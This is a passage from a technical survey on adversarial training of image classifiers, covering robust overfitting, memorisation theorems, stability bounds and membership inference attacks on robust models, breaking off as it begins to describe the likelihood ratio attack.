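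Removal also shrinks the training set, which normally lowers robust accuracy, so any gain from removing hard images comes despite having less data. Lee and colleagues' comparison with easy images controls for training set size but not for class balance, which changes because the hard images come disproportionately from a few classes. When they removed the hardest 10% within each class, TRADES reached 54.22% robust accuracy, compared with 54.64% for unbalanced removal and 54.08% for no removal. Balanced removal also gave lower robust accuracy than unbalanced removal under three other measures of difficulty. These differences are small enough to be partly noise, but the results give little evidence that removal helps when the classes stay balanced.

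In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided several of these problems by reweighting training images instead of removing them. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by the probability that the robust network itself assigned to the correct label under attack, averaged over the epochs so far. After the first cut in the learning rate, they changed the weight of one TRADES loss term at a time for the hardest or easiest 30% of images.

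Raising the weight of the clean-label term on the hardest images from 1 to 1.5 improved clean accuracy but made robust overfitting worse. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The same changes on the easiest images had little effect. The dataset stayed the same and the difficulty ranking came from a robust network, so this is good evidence that fitting the labels of hard images late in training causes part of the overfitting.

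Ge and colleagues also varied the term that penalises changes in output under attack. Reducing it on the hardest images gained more clean accuracy per point of robustness lost than reducing it on the easiest. Increasing it worked better on the easiest images than on the hardest. They therefore recommend weakening the penalty on hard images and strengthening it on easy ones, while still training on the labels of both.

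Results from Dong and colleagues also favour keeping the images. They filtered out images with doubtful labels using Co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each selects examples for the other. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Co-teaching reached a final robust accuracy of 50.52% under PGD, compared with 54.83% for temporal ensembling, which softens the network's targets. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of training data. Under AutoAttack the gap was much smaller (48.49% against 49.62%). Filtering also beat ordinary label smoothing, which keeps all the images but reached 44.39%, so how a method softens the labels matters as much as whether it keeps the images.

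The harm seems to come from training the network to be confident about hard images throughout the perturbation ball. Removing those images prevents this, but also discards information that improves clean accuracy. Giving them softer labels or lower weights keeps more of that information.

### The long-tail argument when the aim is robust accuracy

Feldman argues that memorising a rare example is useful when it helps the model classify other members of the same subgroup. For PGD-AT on CIFAR-100, it helps with unaltered test images but hardly at all with adversarially perturbed ones. A network trained for robust accuracy therefore gains little from memorising most of its rare examples and may lose accuracy on common ones.

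Feldman's theorem still applies to robust networks. An image that a network misclassifies when unaltered also counts as an error under attack, so robust error can never be lower than clean error, and any lower limit on clean error also applies to robust error. At present, that limit matters little in practice. The early-stopped PGD-AT network on CIFAR-100 has a clean error of 43% and a robust error of 73%, so it could misclassify many more unaltered rare images without any increase in robust error, provided it already misclassified them under attack. If robust accuracy came close to clean accuracy, memorising rare examples would become necessary again.

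More data could have the same effect by giving the model enough examples of each rare subgroup to learn from. When Lee and colleagues added a million generated images to a TRADES-based method, DPLS improved robust accuracy by 0.55 points, about half its gain for TRADES without extra data. This is consistent with hard images doing less harm in a larger dataset, but it is only one comparison.

The long-tail argument also has consequences for fairness. Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation will reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups. Removing hard images from robust training could likewise lower clean accuracy on a rare subgroup by removing its only examples. Softening labels may be safer. On CIFAR-10, DPLS raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT on the five hardest classes from 35.98% to 39.44%, and on the five easiest from 67.62% to 68.66%. However, these averages over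 whole classes could hide losses in the rare subgroups within them.

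## Proofs about fitting every point and staying robust

The experiments suggest that a network becomes less robust on new images once it fits its hardest training images. Theorems can show when this has to happen, and how large a network must be to fit its training data robustly. They depend on assumptions about the data, the network or the training procedure, and real images satisfy some of these much better than others.

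### Label noise makes a perfect fit vulnerable

Sanyal and colleagues proved that, on some kinds of data, a little label noise makes every classifier that fits its whole training set vulnerable to attack. Suppose that much of the data lies in $k$ small balls of radius $r$, each containing inputs of only one class. An input falls in one of these balls with probability at least $c_1$, and in any particular ball with probability at least $c_2/k$. Each of the $m$ training labels is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. If

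$$m \;\ge\; \frac{k}{\eta\, c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all $m$ labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at a budget of $2r$.

The proof takes four steps.

1. A training example lands in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/k$.
2. The chance that none of the $m$ examples does so is at most $(1-\eta c_2/k)^m \le e^{-\eta c_2 m/k}$. The condition on $m$ makes this at most $\delta/k$.
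3. Adding up over the $k$ balls, the chance that any ball lacks a mislabelled example is at most $\delta$.
4. Two points in the same ball are at most $2r$ apart. An attacker can therefore move any test input in a ball onto a mislabelled training example, where the classifier gives the wrong label because it has fitted it.

For example, let 100 equally likely balls contain all the data, so that $c_1 = c_2 = 1$. With 1% label noise and a failure probability of 0.05, the condition is

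$$m \;\ge\; \frac{100}{0.01}\,\ln\frac{100}{0.05} \;=\; 10{,}000 \times 7.6 \;\approx\; 76{,}000 .$$

Such a training set has about 760 wrong labels, or between seven and eight per ball. Every classifier that fits it has an adversarial error of 100%, but a classifier that does so can still have zero clean error. It could give the wrong label only at the mislabelled points, and a new input would almost never coincide with one of them.

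This theorem concerns memorisation as capacity, because it assumes only that the classifier fits every label. It also implies that no classifier can fit such a training set robustly at a budget of $2r$, since correctly labelled and mislabelled examples lie within that distance of each other. A robust network must leave some labels unfitted, as Sanyal and colleagues' network did on MNIST.

The theorem's assumption that the balls are small and crowded is the one least likely to hold for real images. At a budget of 8/255, each ball in the example would need hundreds of training images that differ from one another by at most 8/255 at every pixel. Dong and colleagues' experiment with random labels is good evidence that CIFAR-10 has few such images. Their TRADES network fitted 99.55% of the random labels under attack at 8/255, and no classifier can robustly fit two images with different labels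 if their balls overlap. The theorem therefore probably doesn't apply to CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. Sanyal and colleagues themselves note that networks are far more vulnerable in practice than memorised label noise alone would make them.

They also tested the idea on a simplified dataset they call toy-MNIST. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1. They then flipped a fraction of the labels, trained a small network and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255. When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not distinguish the mislabelled examples from the others, so it did not fit them, and both its clean and adversarial error stayed low. When the noise was stronger, the network used it to fit the wrong labels. At a noise variance of 1, clean test error stayed near zero over a range of flipping rates while adversarial error rose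 sharply.

Sanyal and colleagues then projected the network's last-layer representations onto two dimensions. Most adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples. For instance, zeros that the attack made the network classify as ones lay close to the training zeros labelled "1". The network had far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when it had fitted the correct labels but not yet the incorrect labels.

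The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network's last layer tends to place images with the same predicted label near each other anyway. The theorem can't fully explain the result either. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has variance 1, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than 1 at about half their pixels. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.25 cannot turn one copy into another, so the network must have extended the wrong labels well beyond the mislabelled points.

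Another of their theorems shows that robustness can depend on the type of classifier. The inputs lie on a line, in short intervals around whole numbers. Each interval has one true label, but some training labels are wrong. One family of classifiers rounds the input to the nearest whole number and computes the label from its binary digits. These classifiers give every point in an interval the same label, so they cannot fit the wrong labels, and the one with the lowest training error has no clean or adversarial error. Another family can assign labels to arbitrary stretches of the line. A classifier from this family can fit each wrong label by changing its prediction on a tiny stretch around that point. It still has no clean test error, but its adversarial error is at least 10%. The data are artificial, but the example shows that a classifier unable to memorise can be more robust without being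 less accurate.

### Clean generalisation with memorised balls

Label noise cannot be the whole explanation for the gap between robust training and test accuracy, since most labels in CIFAR-10 are correct. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, showed how a network can have this gap with no wrong labels at all. Their construction starts from an ordinary classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ that is accurate on unaltered inputs but not under attack, and overrides it near the training images:

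$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \epsilon \text{ of a training image } x_i, \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proofs assume that inputs from different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart, so balls of radius $\epsilon$ around training images with different labels never overlap. The label stored for each ball is then correct throughout it, so using that label instead of $f_{\text{clean}}$'s prediction doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The classifier is right on every training image under every attack of size at most $\epsilon$. Most new images lie outside the balls, where the classifier is as accurate as $f_{\text{clean}}$ on unaltered images and about as easy to attack.

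The construction almost completely separates the clean and adversarial memorisation scores. If $f_{\text{clean}}$ classifies an image correctly without having trained on it, the image's clean score is 0. If an attack on that image would succeed without the stored ball, its adversarial score is 1. Song and colleagues' PGD-AT network showed a smaller gap, with an average clean score of 0.13 and an average adversarial score of 0.49.

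Li and Li also compared the sizes of the networks required. With $n$ training images of dimension $d$, the overrides add a number of weights proportional to $nd$, up to logarithmic factors. A classifier that is also robust on new images may need a number of weights exponential in $d$, even when a clean classifier of moderate size exists. Memorising the balls can therefore take far fewer weights than learning to be robust, which would explain why training leads to memorisation.

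The exponential requirement holds only for some specially constructed distributions, and CIFAR-10 does not seem to be one of them. Huang and colleagues' network, which was of ordinary size, reached 72% accuracy under AutoAttack. The assumption that classes are well separated is more realistic, because earlier measurements found gaps between classes in common image datasets. Mislabelled near-duplicates would violate this assumption.

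Li and Li tested the effect of network size with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. As they widened a WideResNet-34 tenfold, robust training accuracy rose from 64.19% to 99.57%. The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large at first, then narrowed for the widest networks. This narrowing suggests that wide networks also learn something more general, since robust test accuracy would not improve if the extra weights only stored more balls.

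The construction shows that such a network exists, but not that training finds it. For that, Li and Li analysed a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal $a\,y\,w^*$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label, $w^*$ is a direction shared by all images and $a$ is the strength of the signal. The other patches contain random noise. During training the attack may change only the signal patch, along $w^*$, and its budget is

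$$\epsilon = a\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{polylog}(d)}\right),$$

where $d$ is now the size of a patch and $\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ is a power of its logarithm. The attack can therefore remove almost the whole signal. Training goes through three phases.

1. The network learns the signal direction until its response to an unaltered signal is of order 1.
2. Learning of the signal nearly stops. The network raises its input to a power of at least 2, so a signal that the attack has shrunk to a tenth of its strength produces at most a hundredth of the response. Learning the signal better hardly reduces the loss on attacked images.
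3. The network reduces the remaining loss by fitting the noise patches of each training image, which the attack during training leaves alone.

Li and Li prove that clean test error and robust training error both tend to zero as the dimension grows, while robust test error is at least about one half. The network is robust on training images because it has memorised the noise in each one, which doesn't help on new images because their noise is different.

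Memorisation here means dependence, since the model classifies each training image correctly under attack only because it trained on that image. The result also comes close to storage, because the weights align with each image's noise, but Li and Li do not show that anyone could recover the noise from the weights.

The assumption about the budget is hard to defend for photographs. People still easily recognise CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, so much of the useful signal remains intact. The budget was even larger relative to the signal in Li and Li's simulation, where both were 10. The attack could therefore erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have been robust. The network's 17.5% robust test accuracy, against 100% in training, illustrates that it memorised noise, but does not show that it failed to learn something learnable.

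### A few unlearnable images

In Li and Li's model, the network memorises the noise of every training image. Lee and Chung proved in May 2026 that a few images can ruin robustness on all the others. Their data also have one signal patch and several noise patches, but there are two possible signals. Most training images contain a "learnable" signal in direction $u$, and a few contain an "unlearnable" signal in direction $v$. The network's weights stay perpendicular to $v$ throughout training, so the network cannot respond to the unlearnable signal. The number of unlearnable images lies between a constant and a multiple of $\log d$.

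The theorem compares adversarial training with and without these images.

- If every training image is learnable, the network learns $u$, its response to noise stays at its small initial level, and robust test error tends to zero.
- If there are a few unlearnable images, the network still learns $u$ but also memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable image. Robust test error is then at least $\tfrac12 - o(1)$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that tends to zero.

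The test images in both cases contain only the learnable signal, so memorising a few odd images destroys robustness on ordinary ones. This is a more severe form of the harm to typical images that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100. The proof covers the memorised noise and the test error. Lee and Chung's simulations also show the high training accuracy that is part of robust overfitting. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust training accuracy reached 100% while robust test accuracy collapsed.

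The network memorises noise because nothing else can reduce its remaining loss on the unlearnable images. A rough calculation shows why an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the values in a noise patch have standard deviation $\sigma$, and a filter has learned just enough of the patch to respond to it with a value of 1. The absolute values of the filter's weights then add up to about $0.8/\sigma$. An attacker who changes each value of a new patch by $\epsilon$, in the direction of the corresponding weight's sign, shifts the response by about $0.8\,\epsilon/\sigma$. The theorem assumes $\epsilon > \sigma$, so this shift is at least comparable to the response to a whole memorised patch. The small changes add up in the way Goodfellow and colleagues described.

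The theorem concerns dependence on individual images, and the weights again contain some information about the image's content. Its assumptions are far from real data. The dimension must be at least of order $n^2$, which would be 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10, where an image has only 3,072 values. The theorem also covers only a few images that can never be learned, whereas CIFAR-10 has thousands of images that small robust networks get wrong, and larger networks learn many of them.

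The training attack leaves the noise alone. Lee and Chung defend this as an idealisation, arguing that the failure appears even in such a simple setting. But a real PGD attack changes every pixel, which would discourage the network from relying on fragile noise. The theorem is best read as a possible mechanism, and the evidence that it operates in CIFAR-10 comes from their experiments with different mixtures of images.

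### The law of robustness

The theorems so far concern what a network learns, but others concern how many weights it needs. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. If a classifier with Lipschitz constant $L$ outputs $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, an attacker must move an input by at least $1/L$ to bring the output to zero.

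Their law applies to functions that fit noisy labels. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, meaning the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot predict. If a function with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error at least $\kappa$ below $\sigma^2$, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. An error below the noise level means that the function has fitted some of the noise.

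Ordinary fitting takes about $n$ parameters, one for each equation. With that many, the law gives a Lipschitz constant $L$ of order $\sqrt{d}$, so the guaranteed radius $1/L$ is small in high dimensions. To keep $L$ fixed, the function needs about $nd$ parameters. The number of parameters grows with the square of the guaranteed radius, so doubling the radius takes four times as many parameters.

The proof begins with a single smooth function, chosen before seeing the data. Some high-dimensional distributions, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a sphere, satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that the outputs of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. The function therefore can't be close to $+1$ on a sizeable share of inputs and close to $-1$ on another. With random labels, the chance that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters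 behaves roughly like $e^p$ functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $p$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, though they called the exercise highly speculative. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, they guessed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, well below the 784 pixels in each image, so the law gives one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

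The law concerns the capacity to fit noise smoothly. It doesn't cover a network whose training stops before its error falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could therefore avoid the law's conclusion, and that Rice and colleagues had already found that early stopping works.

The law applies less directly to image classifiers for several reasons. The Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space, whereas adversarial training requires stable answers only near the training images. The noise level of a mostly clean dataset such as CIFAR-10 is small and hard to define. Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry, although the law also holds for mixtures of distributions that do, which might suit data with many subgroups.

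The factor of $d$ in the formula comes from assuming isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a version without this assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. According to Peter (2026) in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is proportional to $\sqrt{n/p}$ for data of bounded size. This bound does not show that robustness requires $d$ times as many parameters.

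Peter considers an intermediate case in which outputs cluster less tightly than isoperimetry requires. The original law still holds if $Q$, which is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of training examples. This limit is about 3 million for CIFAR-10, while a WRN-28-10 has about 36 million weights. Above the limit, Peter's bound is weaker, and a fixed Lipschitz constant requires only about $n\sqrt{d}$ parameters instead of $nd$, which for CIFAR-10 is roughly 3 million instead of 154 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The law's practical implications therefore depend heavily on how tightly outputs cluster on real images, which nobody has measured well.

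A large network may also fail to be robust even when it meets the law's requirement. Peter cites work showing that one simple type of model, in which only the last layer is trained on top of random features, is not robust at any size.

### How the cost depends on the radius

In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) studied how many parameters a network needs to give the right label throughout a ball around each training point, a question closer to adversarial training. The network may behave in any way outside the balls. Their networks used ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and they measured distance in the ℓ2 norm.

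The number of parameters needed depends on $\rho$, the radius of each ball divided by half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. At $\rho = 0$, the network has to fit only the points. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the closest balls with different labels almost touch. The table gives the number of parameters that suffice for any dataset, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the weights attached to the input. The last column gives the corresponding range for a dataset with the size and dimension of CIFAR-10.

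| Range of ρ | Sufficient number of parameters | Range for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | Up to 0.00000007 |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | Up to 0.0036 |
| Above 1/(5√d) | n d² ρ⁴ | Above 0.0036 |

Robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting for the smallest balls, but it takes more for larger ones. In the last range of radii, doubling the radius multiplies the number of parameters that suffices by 16. For a dataset with the size and dimension of CIFAR-10, that number rises from about 47 million at $\rho = 0.1$ to 755 million at $\rho = 0.2$.

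The network in Kim and colleagues' proof first projects the data into fewer dimensions. A suitable projection from $d$ to $m$ dimensions shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, but not the radius of the balls around them. Tiny balls stay separate even in a few dimensions, where fitting them takes few parameters. Larger balls would overlap in so few dimensions, so the network has to keep about $\rho^2 d$ of them.

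Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require this many dimensions. Their example has one point of class 2 at the origin and $d$ points of class 1, each one unit along a different axis. If the first layer has only $m$ neurons, an input can move in $d-m$ independent directions without changing any neuron's value. One of the class 1 points always lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the space these directions span. If the balls are large enough to bridge that distance, the first layer gives the same output for some input of class 1 and some input of class 2. The layer therefore needs at least $\rho^2 d$ neurons. When there are more points than dimensions, the network needs at least on the order of $\rho^2 d^2$ parameters, or about 94,000 in the CIFAR-10 example at $\rho = 0.1$. This is far below 47 million, so much remains unknown.

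In the middle range of the table, the network may give the wrong label in a small part of each ball. Kim and colleagues can make that part as small as they like, but an attacker would look for it. The result for this range is therefore closer to a guarantee against random noise than to one against attack.

These bounds concern only the network's capacity to fit arbitrary labels, and they assume nothing about training or performance on new data. They apply to real images as long as no two identical images have different labels, but they describe the worst dataset of a given size, and real images may be much easier to fit. The ratio $\rho$ also depends on the closest pair of training points with different labels. One mislabelled near-duplicate could push $\rho$ above 1, which makes it impossible to fit every ball, although the network might still fit the balls around all the other points.

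Dong and colleagues' WRN-28-10 fitted random CIFAR-10 labels under attack with only about a quarter of the 154 million parameters expected from $nd$.

### Uniform stability

Uniform stability is a worst-case relative of the memorisation score. It concerns how much a trained model can change when someone replaces a single training example. A training algorithm $A$ is $\beta$-uniformly stable if, for all datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in at most one example,

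$$\sup_z \; \mathbf{E}\big[h(A(S); z) - h(A(S'); z)\big] \;\le\; \beta .$$

Here $h$ is the loss on an example $z$, and the expectation is over the randomness of training. For adversarial training, $h$ is the loss under the worst alteration of $z$.

A memorisation score measures how much a model depends on one image in one dataset. Uniform stability also measures dependence, but it takes the largest effect of replacing one training example over all datasets, replaced examples and test points. If that effect is at most $\beta$, so is the expected generalisation gap. Similarly, Feldman's identity equates the gap with the average memorisation score.

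Worst-case stability is a severe standard for networks that memorise. If $h$ counts mistakes, a single training image with a memorisation score near 1 forces $\beta$ to be close to 1, apart from the small difference between removing and replacing an example. Feldman and Zhang found thousands of strongly memorised images in CIFAR-100, so no useful bound of this kind can hold for their networks. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) makes the related criticism that uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution.

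The theory instead uses smooth losses and small training steps. For standard training with a smooth, convex loss, earlier work showed that $\beta$ is at most proportional to $\alpha T/n$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $T$ the number of steps. More data make training more stable. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, showed that adversarial training loses this property. They bounded the distance between the weights of two networks trained on datasets that differ in one example:

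$$\mathbf{E}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| \;\lesssim\; L\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{L\alpha T}{n},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. The term $L\alpha\sqrt{T}$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. For some losses and datasets, they prove that a term of order $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable once training has taken at least $n$ steps.

The instability comes from jumps in the worst-case perturbation, which Dong and colleagues also blame for PGD-AT's failure on random labels. Xing and colleagues note that a jump can happen once the network has fitted an image almost perfectly. The loss is then nearly flat around the image, so no direction of attack is much stronger than the others, and a small change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst.

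Their bound does not depend on the budget, so its extra term stays the same even as the budget approaches zero and adversarial training becomes standard training. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) fixes this flaw with the same inequality that Dong and colleagues used to explain unstable gradients. If moving an image changes the gradient by at most $K$ times the distance, the jump in the adversarial gradient is at most $2K\epsilon$.

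Their argument follows two training runs that use the examples in the same order.

1. Most steps use an example that both datasets share. With a smooth, convex loss, such a step would not move the two sets of weights further apart. With the adversarial loss, it can add up to $2\alpha K\epsilon$ to the distance.
2. About one step in $n$ uses the example that differs. It can add up to $2\alpha L$.
3. After $T$ steps the expected distance is therefore at most $\alpha T(2K\epsilon + 2L/n)$.

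Multiplying by $L$ turns this into a limit on the robust generalisation gap:

$$\text{robust gap} \;\le\; \underbrace{2LK\epsilon\,\alpha T}_{\text{grows with the budget}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}}_{\text{shrinks with more data}} .$$

Doubling the training set halves the data term but does not change the budget term. With 50,000 examples, the budget term is 500 times the data term if an attack within the budget can change the gradient by just 1% of $L$.

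The bound offers an explanation of robust overfitting. Early in training, each step reduces the training loss by more than it can add to the gap. But the limit on the gap keeps growing with $T$, so further training may eventually do more harm than good. The stopping point that minimises the bound comes earlier for larger budgets. Xiao and colleagues also show that averaging the weights over the course of training halves the limit on the gap.

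Their experiments are broadly consistent with this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a fixed learning rate and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster late in training when the budget was larger. Dong and colleagues' observation that overfitting disappears at 1/255 fits this pattern.

The assumptions fit image classifiers poorly. The derivation above needs the loss to be convex in the weights, which it is not for neural networks. Xiao and colleagues' version for non-convex losses requires step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ at step $t$, unlike the usual schedules. ReLU networks also violate the assumption of smooth gradients. The constants $L$ and $K$ must hold for all weights and inputs, so realistic values could make the limit far larger than any possible gap.

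Later work tries to remove the instability or trace it to a more specific cause. Xing and colleagues propose adding random noise to the weights and images during training, so that training rarely reaches a point where the worst alteration changes abruptly. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) smooths the adversarial loss with a Moreau envelope, a standard technique for non-smooth functions, and reports that this reduces robust overfitting in practice. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes robust overfitting under PGD to the sign function in the attack. An arbitrarily small change in a gradient near zero can flip its sign, which reverses the direction of the full step applied to a pixel.

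More data can practically eliminate robust overfitting despite the budget term, as Wang and colleagues showed with 500,000 generated images. The bound only limits how large the gap can be, and the actual gap can be smaller. The proofs that the budget term is unavoidable concern specially constructed losses and the distance between weights, and two networks with quite different weights can still classify test images in the same way.

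## Membership inference attacks on robust models

In a membership inference attack, someone who has an image and its label queries a model, sees the probabilities it gives, and guesses whether the image was in its training set. The attack may work if training on an image changes the model's output for that image. Membership alone can be sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone whose record was in the training set has that disease.

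### Why the attacks measure dependence

Researchers usually test an attack on equal numbers of members (training examples) and non-members, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. The attack's advantage over guessing is

$$\text{advantage} = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = 2\,(\text{accuracy} - 0.5).$$

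The simplest attack flags every example that the model classifies correctly. Its TPR is the training accuracy and its FPR is the test accuracy, so its advantage equals the generalisation gap, which is also the average memorisation score.

The link also holds for a single image. Suppose the attacker knows how the outputs for an image are distributed among models trained with it and among models trained without it. The attacker's best possible advantage is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of outputs. For the set of all outputs that rank the correct label first, this difference is the memorisation score, so an image with a score of 0.63 is open to an attack with an advantage of at least 0.63, or about 81% accuracy.

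Membership inference can detect a model's dependence on a training image that the memorisation score misses. For example, training on an image may raise the model's confidence from 0.7 to 0.99, which can expose the image to an attack even if its memorisation score is 0. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attack might have succeeded.

### Six defences on three datasets

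Song and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of standard and robust models. They attacked networks trained with six defences. Three use altered training images: PGD-AT, TRADES and distributional adversarial training, which penalises large alterations instead of setting a fixed limit. The other three are forms of verified training that differ in how they calculate the provable limit on the loss.

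The attack flags an image as a member if the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. Song and colleagues applied it to the unaltered image and to a version altered by PGD within the training budget. They chose whichever threshold gave the highest accuracy, so the results favour the attacker. Each cell in the table gives the attack accuracy on unaltered images, then on altered images.

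| Training method | Yale Face (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.85 / 54.27 | 57.12 / 50.95 | 57.43 / 50.86 |
| PGD-AT | 61.69 / 68.83 | 58.32 / 64.49 | 74.89 / 75.67 |
| TRADES | 58.06 / 65.59 | 57.02 / 58.83 | 61.18 / 67.08 |
| Distributional | 62.23 / 64.07 | 57.35 / 59.49 | 67.16 / 64.24 |
| Verified (duality) | 55.90 / 60.40 | 50.58 / 50.42 | – |
| Verified (abstract interpretation) | 65.11 / 65.64 | 50.79 / 50.69 | – |
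| Verified (interval bounds) | 60.45 / 66.28 | 52.13 / 52.06 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the best attack was 57.43% accurate on the standard network and 75.67% accurate on the PGD-AT network, so its advantage rose from 0.15 to 0.51. Altering an image before giving it to the network usually helps attacks on robust networks, because their confidence stays high on altered training images but often falls on altered test images. A standard network's confidence falls on both.

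The accuracy gaps explain much of this. Flagging every image that the PGD-AT network classified correctly when unaltered would give an attack accuracy of only 56.4%, because the clean gap is 12.7 points. Flagging every image that it classified correctly under PGD would give 74.7%, because the robust gap is 49.5 points, and the best attack was only one point better. But using only the network's confidence on unaltered images gave 74.89%, so its clean outputs reveal far more about membership than its clean errors do.

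In another experiment, Song and colleagues altered only some of the CIFAR-10 images during training. The attack's accuracy on clean images was 67.20% when they altered half of the training images, 71.07% when they altered three quarters, and 74.89% when they altered all of them. The clean gap stayed between 12 and 13.5 points, while the robust gap grew from 33 to 49 points. Robust networks with similar clean gaps can therefore leak quite different amounts of membership information.

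Leakage also varied between classes. For the PGD-AT network, the attack's accuracy on clean images ranged from 64% for cars to 90% for cats.

The three verified defences reduced leakage on Fashion-MNIST, although Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences increase it. Those networks classified only 75% to 90% of their training images correctly, and a network leaks little about images it has not fitted. To test this explanation, Song and colleagues used a fifth of CIFAR-10, which a verified network could fit. Attack accuracy rose from 71.50% under standard training to 78.50% at a perturbation budget of 0.75/255. It fell to 72.69% at 1.5/255, where the network began to misclassify its training images. On Yale Face, where the verified networks also fitted their training data, an attack that used the provable lower limit on confidence reached 76.05% accuracy, the highest for that dataset.

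### Budget and training-set size

For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, a larger perturbation budget meant more leakage. The best attack had an accuracy of 66.54% at 2/255, 72.43% at 4/255 and 75.67% at 8/255.

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, shows that the relationship can also go the other way. Hayes analysed a linear classifier for two classes, $y = \pm 1$, in which every feature is Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Leakage is measured by the loss gap, which is the average test loss minus the average training loss. For a budget $\epsilon$ below $\mu$, adversarial training has a larger loss gap than standard training once the number of training examples satisfies

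$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{\mu+\epsilon}{\mu-\epsilon}.$$

If $\sigma = 10\mu$ and $\epsilon = \mu/2$, this happens with more than about 110 examples. At $\epsilon = 2\mu$, adversarial training has the smaller gap for every $n$.

The reason lies in how training sets each weight. Multiply a feature by the label and average it over the training set. Standard training gives the weight the sign of this average, so a few examples can change the weight only if the average is near zero. Adversarial training keeps the weight only if the average is larger than $\epsilon$, and otherwise sets it to zero. When $\epsilon$ is below $\mu$, this cut-off is nearer to the true mean than zero is, so the weight depends more on which examples happen to be in the training set. (Hayes's formula reverses the weight below the cut-off, although zero gives a lower loss. Correcting this halves the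 difference between the two loss gaps but does not change which is larger.)

The private case is not useful. With $\epsilon = 2\mu$, an attacker can turn the average example of one class into the average example of the other, so no classifier can be robust. Hayes acknowledges that such altered examples should have a different label.

Hayes's experiments with real images used the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. With only 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 training images, a robust ResNet-18 was less vulnerable to membership inference than a standard one. As the training set grew, attack accuracy fell for both networks, but it fell faster for the standard one, and on the full dataset the robust network was more vulnerable. These results refute the idea that robust training always increases leakage, but they matter less in practice because few people would deploy a classifier trained on 500 images.

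### The likelihood ratio attack

Hayes and Song et al. each applied a single threshold to all images, which works poorly for unusual ones. A network may be 99.97% confident on an easy image it never trained on, while 98% confidence on a very unusual image may be possible only if the network trained on it.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes this into account. Li and colleagues applied it to robust networks.

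1. Train 128 networks with the same method as the target on random halves of the data, as in the comparison of average memorisation scores.
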